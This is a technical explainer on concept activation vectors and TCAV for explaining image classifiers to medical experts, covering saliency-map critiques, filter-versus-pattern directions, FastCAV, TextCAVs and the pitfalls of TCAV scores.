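# Explaining neural network decisions to domain experts with concept activation vectors and regression concept vectors

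## Networks, activations and the demand for explanations in an expert's terms

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal state that represents a concept a person can name, such as "striped" or, in a photograph of the back of the eye, "microaneurysm". Researchers use CAVs to explain a network's decisions to people who know the subject but not the network, such as ophthalmologists, pathologists and radiologists. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), published at a conference in 2018, introduced CAVs and a procedure that uses them, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Regression concept vectors, a later extension, represent quantities that experts measure, such as the area of a cell nucleus.

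People demand explanations because a network can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. It scores well as long as the test photographs resemble the training photographs, but it can fail badly when the cars appear somewhere else. The stakes are higher in medicine. In *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) argued that physicians, regulators and patients need to understand a diagnostic system in order to trust it. They added that medical professionals, most of whom do not work with deep learning, particularly need to see its decisions in terms of features from their own field. However, a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology rated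 explainability as only recommended for AI-based biomarkers, and performance and generalisability as essential, according to Innani, You and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*.

### From photograph to probability

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Kim and colleagues cite this work for their own medical test. The scale has five steps: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The training set held more than 1.6 million photographs. Each photograph enters the network as 779 by 779 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 1.8 million numbers.

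These numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and sends the results to the next layer. The list of numbers a layer produces for one photograph is that layer's activation, written **a**. One can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, often many thousands.

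The final layer gives one raw score per grade, the logit. Since everything after a chosen layer depends only on what that layer produced, the logit for a grade is a function of the layer's activation, h(**a**). The usual way to turn logits into probabilities is the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

P(grade c) = exp(h_c) / Σ_k exp(h_k)

Suppose a photograph gets the logits 0.5, 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 and −2.0 for the five grades in order. The exponentials are 1.65, 7.39, 2.72, 0.37 and 0.14, which add up to 12.26, so "mild" gets a probability of 7.39/12.26, or 0.60. If the logit for "moderate" falls from 1.0 to −1.0 and the others stay the same, the probability of "mild" rises to 0.75, although the evidence for it has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason when they visualised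 what a network had learned about a class, and Kim and colleagues use logits too.

The gradient of a function is a list with one entry per input, and each entry gives the rate at which the output changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the logit is h = a₁ × a₂. At the activation (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 3), so raising a₂ by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03. At (0, 4) the gradient is (4, 0), so small changes in a₂ alone don't affect the logit. Because the gradient depends on the point where it is computed, it generally differs between photographs. Software can compute it in a single backward pass through the network, with respect to either the pixels or the activation of any intermediate layer.

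The last tool is the linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, adds a constant and outputs "yes" if the result is positive, so its decision boundary in activation space is flat. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained such classifiers on the activations of finished networks. They called them probes and compared them to thermometers, because one can insert a probe at any layer and training it doesn't change the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, probes trained to identify the object in a photograph were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the last. The later layers are computed entirely from the earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the photograph, but they make that information easier to extract with a flat boundary.

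### Saliency maps

Most early explanations of medical image networks used none of this internal structure. Singh and colleagues found that most papers relied on attribution methods, which assign a number to every pixel, partly because ready-made software existed for any network. The simplest of these methods is the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues. It takes the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each pixel, keeps the largest absolute value over the three colours and displays the result as a picture. The bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

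Such a map shows an ophthalmologist where the important pixels are, but not what they depict. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel and an early sign of retinopathy, covers about seven pixels at the resolution that Krause and colleagues used. When their specialists disagreed about a photograph, it was often over whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which in the absence of other findings decides between "mild" and "moderate". Dust and lens artefacts that resembled microaneurysms caused further disagreements. A saliency map that highlights the spot is compatible with all of these readings. Innani and colleagues make the same criticism in pathology, where heatmaps show which regions matter and how much, while pathologists reason about glandular differentiation or the variation in shape among nuclei.

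A saliency map also describes only one photograph, because the gradient is computed separately for each. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures, one of which has brighter ears in its saliency map. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", a user would have to inspect many pictures and form an impression. A saliency map is a local explanation, which explains one prediction, but answering the question about ears requires a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over a whole class.

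Kim and colleagues tested whether people could tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the image, then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to determine whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty workers recruited online looked at saliency maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a poor result for saliency maps, although the workers were not experts on anything in the pictures and did not see TCAV scores for comparison.

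By 2018 some researchers also doubted whether the maps reflect the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps. Those from Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative values on the backward pass, did not change, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, did change, as they should. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, even though the signs of the values were no longer related to those in the original map, so inspecting maps by eye is a bad way to choose between methods.

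In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant **m** to every input **x** and subtracted **w**·**m** from the constant term b of each first-layer unit with weights **w**. The two changes cancel, since **w**·(**x** + **m**) + b − **w**·**m** = **w**·**x** + b, so the second network makes the same predictions as the first. Its gradients are also the same, but methods that multiply the gradient by the input give a different map because the input has shifted. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) included plain gradients in their tests. They searched for imperceptible changes to an image that kept the predicted label but moved the bright region of the map.

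These results are evidence against particular methods more than against gradients in general. Ghorbani and colleagues had to search deliberately for their images, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass is sensitive to randomised weights. The randomisation test has become a routine check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to its own maps. The issue also applies to concept activation vectors, since TCAV uses the gradient of a logit too. It takes the gradient with respect to a layer's activation and measures its component along the direction of a named concept.

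### A translation into the user's concepts

Kim and colleagues represent a network's state in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, and human thinking in another space whose axes are concepts. They define an interpretation as a function from the first space to the second, and speak of linear interpretability when that function is linear. They do not expect an interpretation to be perfect or to cover every concept that people have.

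Nobody can list the basic dimensions of human thought, so the method lets the user define a concept by example. For stripes, the user collects photographs of striped things (the concept set) and other photographs, usually random ones (the reference set), then runs both sets through the trained network. A linear classifier, or probe, is trained to separate their activations at some layer, and the CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The method then puts the probe to a new use by testing whether the logit for "zebra" rises when the activation of a zebra photograph moves slightly in that direction.

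The paper lists four aims. Accessibility means that the user needs little or no expertise in machine learning. Customization means that the user can ask about any concept, including one that nobody considered when training the network. Plug-in readiness means that the method works without retraining or modifying the network, which matters to a hospital or company that already has a model that performs well. Global quantification means that the method gives one number for a whole class of inputs, which addresses the problem of the cat's ears.

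The method can work with little data. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used a search engine to gather 30 pictures per concept and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This agrees with earlier visualisations in which a network's image of a dumbbell included an arm. But users define the concept through the examples they choose. If all the microaneurysm photographs come from one clinic's camera, the direction may have as much to do with the camera as with the lesion. A single number for a class also gives a doctor little information about the individual patient they have to make a decision about.

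### Encoded, used, helpful

Papers on concept explanations often conflate three questions: whether the network's activations encode the concept, whether the prediction depends on it, and whether telling an expert about it helps them. A positive answer to one does not imply a positive answer to the next.

Probes test what a layer encodes, and they can succeed even when the layer has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Passing the images through its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Even in a trained network, the activations might encode the make of the camera or the age of the patient because the photograph contains that information, even if neither affects the grade. In the two-number example above, a₂ could track microaneurysms perfectly, yet at the activation (0, 4) a small change in it would still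 not change the logit.

Dependence therefore needs a test in which something changes and one watches the output. Innani and colleagues call this property causal validity. They separate it from causability, by which they mean that the explanation gives a pathologist a useful and clinically meaningful understanding. The separation is right, but their way of assessing causability, by expert agreement and fit with established clinical criteria, seems to me*

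asure* plausibility more than help. An explanation that exposes a network's reliance on the edge of the slide would score low, and yet a pathologist who reads it learns something valuable, namely to distrust the prediction. Singh and colleagues saw the same danger in expert ratings, which can favour methods that match the observer's expectations over methods that are faithful, that is, that report what the network computes. Whether an explanation helps is a question about people and their decisions, and only studies of experts at work can settle it.

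### Concept bottleneck models

One can also build the concepts into the network from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) studies networks of the form f(g(x)), where g predicts a fixed list of concepts from the input x, and f predicts the final label from those concept values alone. Its medical example grades the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays using ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value, and the grade changes accordingly. TCAV, by contrast, is a post hoc method, applied to a network after training.

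The architecture of a bottleneck model guarantees that the prediction depends on the input only through the predicted concept values, but whether the value labelled "bone spur" tracks bone spurs still has to be checked on new X-rays. On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were about as accurate as a standard network, with a typical error in the grade of 0.42 to 0.44 compared with 0.44, though the standard network did better at identifying bird species. The main drawback is that every training image needs annotations for every concept. For a training set like that of Krause and colleagues, this would mean annotating 1.6 million photographs, whereas TCAV might need a few dozen per concept.

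Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the ten clinical variables from the standard network's activations. The probes' typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the bottleneck models. This matters for every post hoc method because a network can grade knees well without its activations being organized around the concepts radiologists use. In that case, a direction fitted after training may represent a concept poorly.

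## Learning a direction for a concept from examples

Using a classifier's boundary is one way to get a CAV from a concept set and a reference set. Researchers have since proposed other methods, and the resulting directions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

### From two sets of photographs to a vector

To get a CAV for microaneurysms, an ophthalmologist first collects a concept set, which need not come from the network's training data, and a random reference set of about the same size. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the size of both sets on three networks and recommend at least 60 photographs per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for dumbbells.

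Next she picks a layer and runs every photograph through the network up to that layer. In many image networks, a layer's output is a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, and each cell in the grid covers one part of the photograph. Kim and colleagues flatten the stack into a single list, whose length is the grid's width times its height times the number of channels. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, this comes to 7 × 7 × 2,048, or 100,352 numbers per photograph, and in some recent networks the list has more than a million.

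She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of lists apart. Its boundary consists of the points where **w**·**a** + b = 0. If **a** and **a′** both lie on the boundary, then **w**·(**a** − **a′**) = 0. The weight vector **w** is therefore perpendicular to every direction within the boundary, and it points towards the concept's side. Dividing by its length gives the CAV:

**v** = **w** / ‖**w**‖

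With 120 photographs in 100,352 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Infinitely many boundaries do this, and the training rule determines which one the analyst gets. The most common classifier for CAVs, the linear support vector machine (SVM), favours the boundary with the widest gap between the sets. Logistic regression and ridge regression use other criteria and generally give somewhat different directions.

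### Contrasting one concept with another

Training against a random reference set gives a direction that separates "striped" from everything else. Related concepts then get similar directions, and Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair. To tell such concepts apart, they train the classifier on one concept set against the other and call the result a relative CAV. With three or more concepts, they train it on each concept against the rest combined, for instance striped photographs against dotted and meshed ones. They used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and diabetic retinopathy.

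A relative CAV needs careful reading, because it depends on both concepts. This is easiest to see if one skips the classifier and simply subtracts mean activations, written **μ**:

(**μ**_striped − **μ**_random) − (**μ**_dotted − **μ**_random) = **μ**_striped − **μ**_dotted

The random photographs cancel out, and a step along the remaining direction both adds stripes and removes dots. This step can raise the logit for a class even if adding stripes alone would lower it, provided that adding dots would lower it more.

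*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds contrasts of this kind automatically. It proposes visual attributes for each class, such as a yellow beak, and uses a segmentation model to cut out the matching regions. To get a concept's direction, it subtracts the mean activation of other concepts' regions from the mean activation of the concept's own regions. Cutting out the regions helps keep the background out of the direction, which is hard to do with whole photographs.

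### Checking a vector against new images

A perfect boundary between the training photographs is weak evidence that the layer encodes the concept, so the main check uses photographs that the classifier has not seen. Kim and colleagues held out a test set one third the size of the training set. If half the test photographs are examples of the concept, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, and an accuracy well above that is evidence that the layer encodes the concept in a form that a flat boundary can separate. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) uses accuracy only to check whether the layer encodes the concept, and tests separately whether the prediction uses it.

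Classifier accuracy also varies by layer, which helps in choosing a layer. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, classifiers for colours did well at every layer, while those for objects and people improved towards the output. By contrast, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 encoded textures better than the last ones. They trained the network from scratch and computed CAVs for textures after each pass through the training data. When they ranked the concepts by accuracy over all of training, "wave" came first in the first block of layers and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. Information available at one layer can be lost by a later one, so a poor CAV at one layer doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

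Medical concepts have proved harder to learn. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a network on part of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, and computed CAVs for 16 findings such as pleural fluid and heart size. Average accuracy was 71% or 72% with each of three ways of computing the vectors, compared with 81% to 95% for textures in networks trained on everyday photographs. Some of the errors may come from the labels, which software had extracted from the reports.

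In the same experiment, Schmalwasser and colleagues also tried a reference set of X-rays whose reports explicitly ruled the finding out. Accuracy fell for all three methods, which is surprising because this set should give a cleaner contrast. They suspect a problem with how they sampled these X-rays. Another possibility is that random X-rays differ from the concept set in more than the finding, for example because the patients are less ill, which may have made the original task too easy.

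Kim and colleagues added two visual checks. In the first, they sorted photographs by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV. The top three pictures of stripes for a "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for a "model women" CAV showed women wearing them. Sorting can expose a bias in the concept set, as the "CEO" direction is evidently closely associated with suits. In the second check, they started from a random image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to increase the activation along the CAV. The resulting images for "knitted", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" resembled their concepts. Both checks rely on someone looking at selected pictures, so they are weaker evidence than accuracy on a test set.

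All of these checks test whether a vector can pick out the concept's photographs. TCAV also needs the vector to match the way activations change when the concept appears, because it moves an activation along the vector and measures the change in the logit.

### Filters and patterns

A small example shows how far apart the two requirements can be. Let c be 1 if a photograph contains a lesion and 0 if it does not, and let d be its brightness, which is independent of c. Suppose that a layer produces two numbers, the first affected by both lesion and brightness and the second by brightness alone:

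**a** = (c + d, d)

Let the logit for disease be h = a₁ + 2a₂. With three levels of brightness, the values are as follows.

| Brightness | Activation, no lesion | Activation, lesion | Logit, no lesion | Logit, lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | 6 | 7 |

At every brightness, adding a lesion raises the logit by exactly 1. A good explanation should therefore report that lesions count towards the diagnosis.

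The classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, because a₁ − a₂ = c. Its boundary is a₁ − a₂ = 0.5, with normal (1, −1). A step along this normal changes the logit by 1 − 2 = −1, which incorrectly suggests that lesions count against the diagnosis. The mean activations are (1, 1) without a lesion and (2, 1) with one, so the difference of means is (1, 0). A step along it changes the logit by +1, which is correct. Scaling both vectors to length 1 would not change the signs of these results.

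The classifier goes wrong here because its second weight is −1. That weight helps detect lesions by subtracting the brightness mixed into the first number, but moving an activation in the classifier's direction also darkens the photograph. Moving an activation by (1, −1) has the same effect as raising c by 2 and lowering d by 1. The logit is c + 3d, so it changes by 2 − 3 = −1, because the loss of brightness outweighs the gain in lesions.

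A vector that reads a concept out of activations is called a filter, and the direction in which activations move when the concept changes is called a pattern. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, brought this distinction to CAVs from brain imaging, where Stefan Haufe and colleagues had described it in 2014. Both vectors come from a linear regression, but the regressions run in opposite directions. If t is the label, a filter **f** predicts the label from the activation, and a pattern **p** predicts the activation from the label:

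filter: t ≈ **f**·**a** + b

pattern: **a** ≈ t**p** + **b**

The least-squares solution for the pattern is the covariance of the activations with the label, divided by the variance of the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, coded as 1 or 0, this reduces to the difference of means:

**p** = cov(**a**, t) / var(t) = **μ**_concept − **μ**_reference

A pattern can be a poor detector. In the example, (1, 0)·**a** equals c + d, so a bright photograph without a lesion scores higher than a dark one with a lesion. With the cut-off halfway between the two means, at 1.5, the pattern classifies four of the six photographs correctly, while the filter classifies all six correctly. The filter would also pass the sorting test. An analyst who relied on the original paper's checks would have good reason to accept the filter, and would then get the sign of the lesion's effect wrong.

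The formula for linear discriminant analysis, another standard classifier, shows when the two vectors agree. Its filter is

**f** ∝ **Σ**⁻¹(**μ**_concept − **μ**_reference)

where **Σ** is the covariance of the activations within each set, that is, how they vary among photographs with the same label. If the activations vary equally in all directions without being correlated, **Σ** is a multiple of the identity matrix, and filter and pattern point the same way. They also agree if **Σ** stretches the difference of means without turning it. Had brightness affected only the second number, so that **a** = (c, d), both vectors would have been (1, 0).

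Between these extremes, the filter depends on how noisy the activations are. Suppose brightness has a variance of 1 and each of the two numbers also carries independent noise with variance s². The filter is then (1 + s², −1). Without noise it is (1, −1), and a step along it lowers the logit. With s² = 1 it is (2, −1), and the logit doesn't change. With s² = 9 it is (10, −1), and the logit rises. The network and the effect of a lesion are the same in all three cases.

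Units cause a similar problem. Multiplying the first number by ten makes the pattern's first entry ten times larger, matching the change in the activations, but shrinks the filter's first entry to a tenth of its size. Pahde and colleagues prove this for logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. They note that rescaling the activations would avoid the problem, but that people who train CAVs commonly skip this step.

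The difference of means has its own weakness, because the direction includes anything that differs between the two sets. If the photographs with lesions were half a unit brighter on average, the direction would be (1.5, 0.5) and a step along it would raise the logit by 2.5 instead of 1, whereas the classifier would still return (1, −1).

### Evidence from networks with a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction of a concept in a real network, so Pahde and colleagues used images in which they controlled the concept. They added a printed timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-photograph dataset, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds whose class depends on a single body part. For each image they could produce a version without the concept, and they took the difference between the two activations as the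 true direction.

The difference of means was closer to this direction than the SVM's normal was at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The theory predicts both results. The test suits the difference of means because the "true" direction is itself a difference between activations, but an analyst also needs that difference when asking what would happen if a lesion appeared.

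The choice of vector also affected the conclusions about the networks. Each class of bird differed from the others only in its defining part, so a network had to use that part. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, steps along the difference of means changed the logit in the same direction for every bird in a class, as expected. Steps along the classifiers' normals did not, which made the part look less important than it was. In ResNet18, all the vectors gave the expected result.

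Pahde and colleagues then tried to make networks stop relying on the inserted timestamp by retraining them with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's vector. They measured the share of the prediction that a heatmap method attributed to the timestamp. In VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 26% when the vector came from the difference of means, but only to between 54% and 60% when it came from any of four kinds of classifier. In the other two networks, the share barely changed with any vector.

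They consider a filter better than a pattern for determining whether a concept is present in an image, for example to feed concept values into a bottleneck model.

### Computing the difference of means at scale

The difference of means goes by several names. Pahde and colleagues call it PatternCAV. Elisha and colleagues use it too, and credit work by Martin and Weller from 2019 with showing that it withstands perturbations better than a classifier's normal does. The method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, FastCAV, subtracts the mean of both sets together from the mean of the concept set. With n_c concept photographs and n_r reference photographs, this gives

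**μ**_concept − (n_c **μ**_concept + n_r **μ**_reference) / (n_c + n_r) = n_r / (n_c + n_r) × (**μ**_concept − **μ**_reference)

FastCAV is therefore PatternCAV multiplied by a positive number. The two are identical after scaling to length 1, so findings about one apply to the other.

Schmalwasser and colleagues developed FastCAV for speed. It computes a mean, which takes one pass through the activations, whereas training an SVM takes many. Across eight image networks, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times as fast as the SVM, and up to 63.6 times as fast. Speed matters because a TCAV analysis repeats the computation with many different reference sets, often for dozens of concepts and several layers. For RegNetY, whose layers produce an average of 1.9 million numbers per image, the SVM computations had not finished after four days.

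The gain in speed did not cost accuracy on average, although other classifiers did slightly better:

- In six of the seven networks for which the SVM finished, FastCAV separated concept images from random ones slightly better than the SVM did. The averages ranged from 82% to 95% for FastCAV and from 81% to 93% for the SVM.
- In a smaller comparison, ridge regression was more accurate than FastCAV in six of eight networks, by one to four percentage points, but took at least 20 times as long.
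- Linear discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix was less accurate than FastCAV in seven of eight networks and fell to 63% in one. This is unsurprising, since 120 images are far too few to estimate the covariances of hundreds of thousands of numbers.

These averages include some failures. At one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM reached 95% for a concept and FastCAV only 55%. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute such cases to means that lie close together compared with the spread of the activations. The same would happen in the lesion example if brightness varied evenly between 0 and 10 instead of between 0 and 2. The filter would still be right every time, but the difference of means would be right only 55% of the time.

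The direction (1, 0) would still be correct then, but it would be hard to estimate. With 60 photographs in each set, the average brightness of the two sets would typically differ by about 0.5 by chance. That difference affects both numbers and shifts the apparent effect on the logit by about 1.5, which is more than the effect of the lesion. Low accuracy is therefore a reason to distrust a difference of means, even though its purpose is not to classify accurately.

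Schmalwasser and colleagues present FastCAV as a replacement for the SVM that leads to the same insights. The average cosine similarity between the FastCAV and SVM vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, which corresponds to angles of 26 to 36 degrees. At the last layer before the output of RegNetY it was 0.675, or about 48 degrees. In the lesion example, an angle of 45 degrees between the filter and the pattern was enough to reverse the sign. Still, when Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated some of the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the two methods broadly agreed. With both, "polka-dotted" mattered more than "zigzagged" for the class "ladybug". An analyst can compute both vectors with little extra computation. If they disagree about the sign of an effect, the difference of means is the better guide, provided that the two sets of photographs differ only in the concept.

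### Vectors from a text description

Sixty labelled images are easy to collect for stripes, but not for a finding that only a specialist can recognise. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) describe the concept with a phrase or sentence instead of example images. They use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which represents an image and a matching caption as similar lists of numbers. Because these lists differ from the activations of the network under study, Nicolson, Gal and Noble train a linear map H from CLIP's space to the network's and a second map G in the opposite direction.

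The training minimises two kinds of error. The first, the reconstruction loss, compares the two descriptions of the same image, **x** in CLIP's space and **a** in the network's:

‖H(**x**) − **a**‖² + ‖G(**a**) − **x**‖²

This formula cannot include text, because the network accepts only images and has no activation for a sentence. The second error, the cycle loss, can include text because it maps each item to the other space and back and penalises any change. For a sentence with CLIP description **s**, the cycle loss is ‖G(H(**s**)) − **s**‖, and the terms for images are similar. After training, the vector for a concept is H(**s**), so Nicolson and colleagues need only one pass through CLIP to test a new concept.

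They apply the method to the layer just before the output, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations. The logit's gradient is therefore the same for every image, so measuring the response to a concept doesn't require images either.

Their main test used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They removed every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so that a network could learn to recognise the device instead of the disease. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how strongly each one's vector raised the logit for atelectasis. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned support devices and 2 related to atelectasis itself, compared with 13 and 28 for a network trained on the original data. The problem was much harder to see in ordinary testing, where the network's average AUC over the five labels (a measure of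 accuracy for which 0.5 is chance) fell only from 0.83 to 0.81.

This is good evidence that the method can reveal a strong bias, although Nicolson and colleagues had planted the bias and labelled the sentences themselves. Weaker signals would be harder to interpret. For the network trained on the original data, the top five sentences for "No Finding" included one about a fractured wire in the breastbone. Nicolson and colleagues list three possible causes of such results but could not tell which was responsible: the network may really respond to the unexpected feature, the map from CLIP may be inaccurate, or the gradient may be noisy. Without labelled images, the analyst also has no test set for checking the vector's accuracy.

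A text vector has no reference set, so it keeps the component that all the text vectors share. This component adds the same amount to every concept's effect on the logit, which can change an effect's sign but not the order of the effects. The ranking of sentences is therefore more trustworthy than the sign of any one sentence's effect.

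## Measuring how a prediction responds to a concept

TCAV tests whether a prediction depends on a concept by measuring how the logit changes with a small step along the CAV. It does this for every input of a class and counts how often the logit rises.

### Conceptual sensitivity

Kim and colleagues call the response for a single input its conceptual sensitivity. If **a** is the activation, h the logit of the class and **v** the CAV, scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is

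S = lim_{ε→0} [h(**a** + ε**v**) − h(**a**)] / ε = ∇h(**a**)·**v**

The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the results.

The logit h = a₁ × a₂ from the earlier example has the gradient (1, 3) at the activation (3, 1). If the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3. A step of 0.01 along the CAV moves the activation to (3.006, 1.008) and raises the logit from 3 to about 3.03. At (0, 4), the gradient is (4, 0) and the sensitivity is 2.4, so the same concept can matter more for one photograph than for another.

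Because the gradient does not depend on the concept, a program needs only one forward and one backward pass per photograph. It can then test any number of concepts with dot products.

The size of a sensitivity depends on the layer's units. Multiplying every activation at a layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would leave the network's predictions and the direction of a difference of means unchanged, but would shrink every sensitivity to a tenth. One can therefore compare only the signs of sensitivities between layers or networks, not their sizes. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, see this unknown scale as the reason TCAV keeps only the sign.

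### The TCAV score

The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs with a positive sensitivity. If X_k is the set of inputs with the label k, then

TCAV score = |{x in X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|

If 80 out of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means a small step towards the concept raises the logit for every input of the class. A score of 0.5 means it does so for half of them, which can happen because the concept hardly matters or because it has large effects in opposite directions, as when extra brightness raises the logit for dark photographs and lowers it for bright ones.

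A score of 0 means that the step never raises the logit. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so it can show that a negative effect is common but not that it is strong. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) therefore go too far in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* when they read a low score as a strong negative effect. Schnoor and colleagues also point out that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive, so a concept with no effect gets the same score as one that always lowers the logit.

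A score of 0.8 means that the sensitivity to stripes is positive for 80% of the photographs. It does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision. When Schrouff and colleagues tested a network on photographs of basketball, the concepts "ball", "jersey", "floor" and "hoop" each scored 1, so the scores cannot be shares of one decision, which would add up to at most 1. Stripes also need not be visible in 80% of the photographs, because a photograph without stripes can have a positive sensitivity if adding them would raise the logit.

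Keeping only the sign also discards a lot of information, as two sets of five sensitivities show.

| Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, −2 | 0.8 | −0.392 |

The concept in the second row has the more consistently positive influence according to the TCAV score, but its mean sensitivity is negative and much larger in magnitude than that of the concept in the first row. The mean also has a weakness, because a single photograph determines its sign in the second row. An analyst can avoid choosing between the two summaries by plotting all the sensitivities.

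Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account. Captum, a library of explanation methods, now lets users combine sensitivities by sign or by magnitude, according to its documentation page *Concept-based Interpretability*. One possible measure divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of all the absolute values. It gives 0.67 for the first row and 0.02 for the second. The Br score for regression concept vectors also uses the size of the sensitivities.

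Schnoor and colleagues propose a compromise in which an input with a sensitivity near zero counts as about 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. They replace the yes-or-no count with the average of Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With α = 1, the first row scores 0.53 and the second 0.41, so the second concept is now on the negative side. But the result depends on α. The second row scores 0.67 with α = 100, and its score approaches the original 0.8 as α grows further. They recommend setting α separately for each input, according to how much its sensitivity varies between CAVs computed from different examples.

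### When the score can only be 0 or 1

At the layer just before the output, the logit is usually a weighted sum of the activations, h(**a**) = **w**·**a** + b. Its gradient, **w**, is the same for every input, as it was for TextCAVs, so the sensitivity, **w**·**v**, is also the same. A single CAV therefore gives a score of 1 if the sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise, regardless of how important the concept is.

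In the lesion example, a step along the difference of means raised the logit, and a step along the classifier's normal lowered it. The first vector gives a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible, and the second gives a score of 0, the lowest. Both ways of computing the vector are reasonable, and testing more photographs of the class would not remove the difference between the scores.

Published scores for this layer can still lie between 0 and 1 because analysts usually average over many CAVs, each with its own reference set. An average of 0.7 over ten CAVs means that seven of them gave 1 and three gave 0. It reflects disagreement among the CAVs and does not mean "70% of the photographs".

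Another possible cause lies in the software. According to PyTorch Concepts' *torch concepts.nn.functional.tcav score*, a documentation page for another library, the official TCAV code does not use the gradient of the class output, as the original paper does. It uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is −log P(class k). If s_j = **w**_j·**v** is the sensitivity of class j's logit and p_j the probability of class j, a step along the CAV lowers this loss at the rate

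s_k − Σ_j p_j s_j

This rate varies between photographs because the probabilities do. Suppose a step towards "striped" changes the logits for zebra, tiger and horse at rates of 1, 2 and 0. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the result for zebra is 1 − (0.6 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. For one with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1 − (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) = −0.2. The second result is negative because the network already gives tiger a probability of 0.3, and the step raises the tiger logit faster than the zebra logit.

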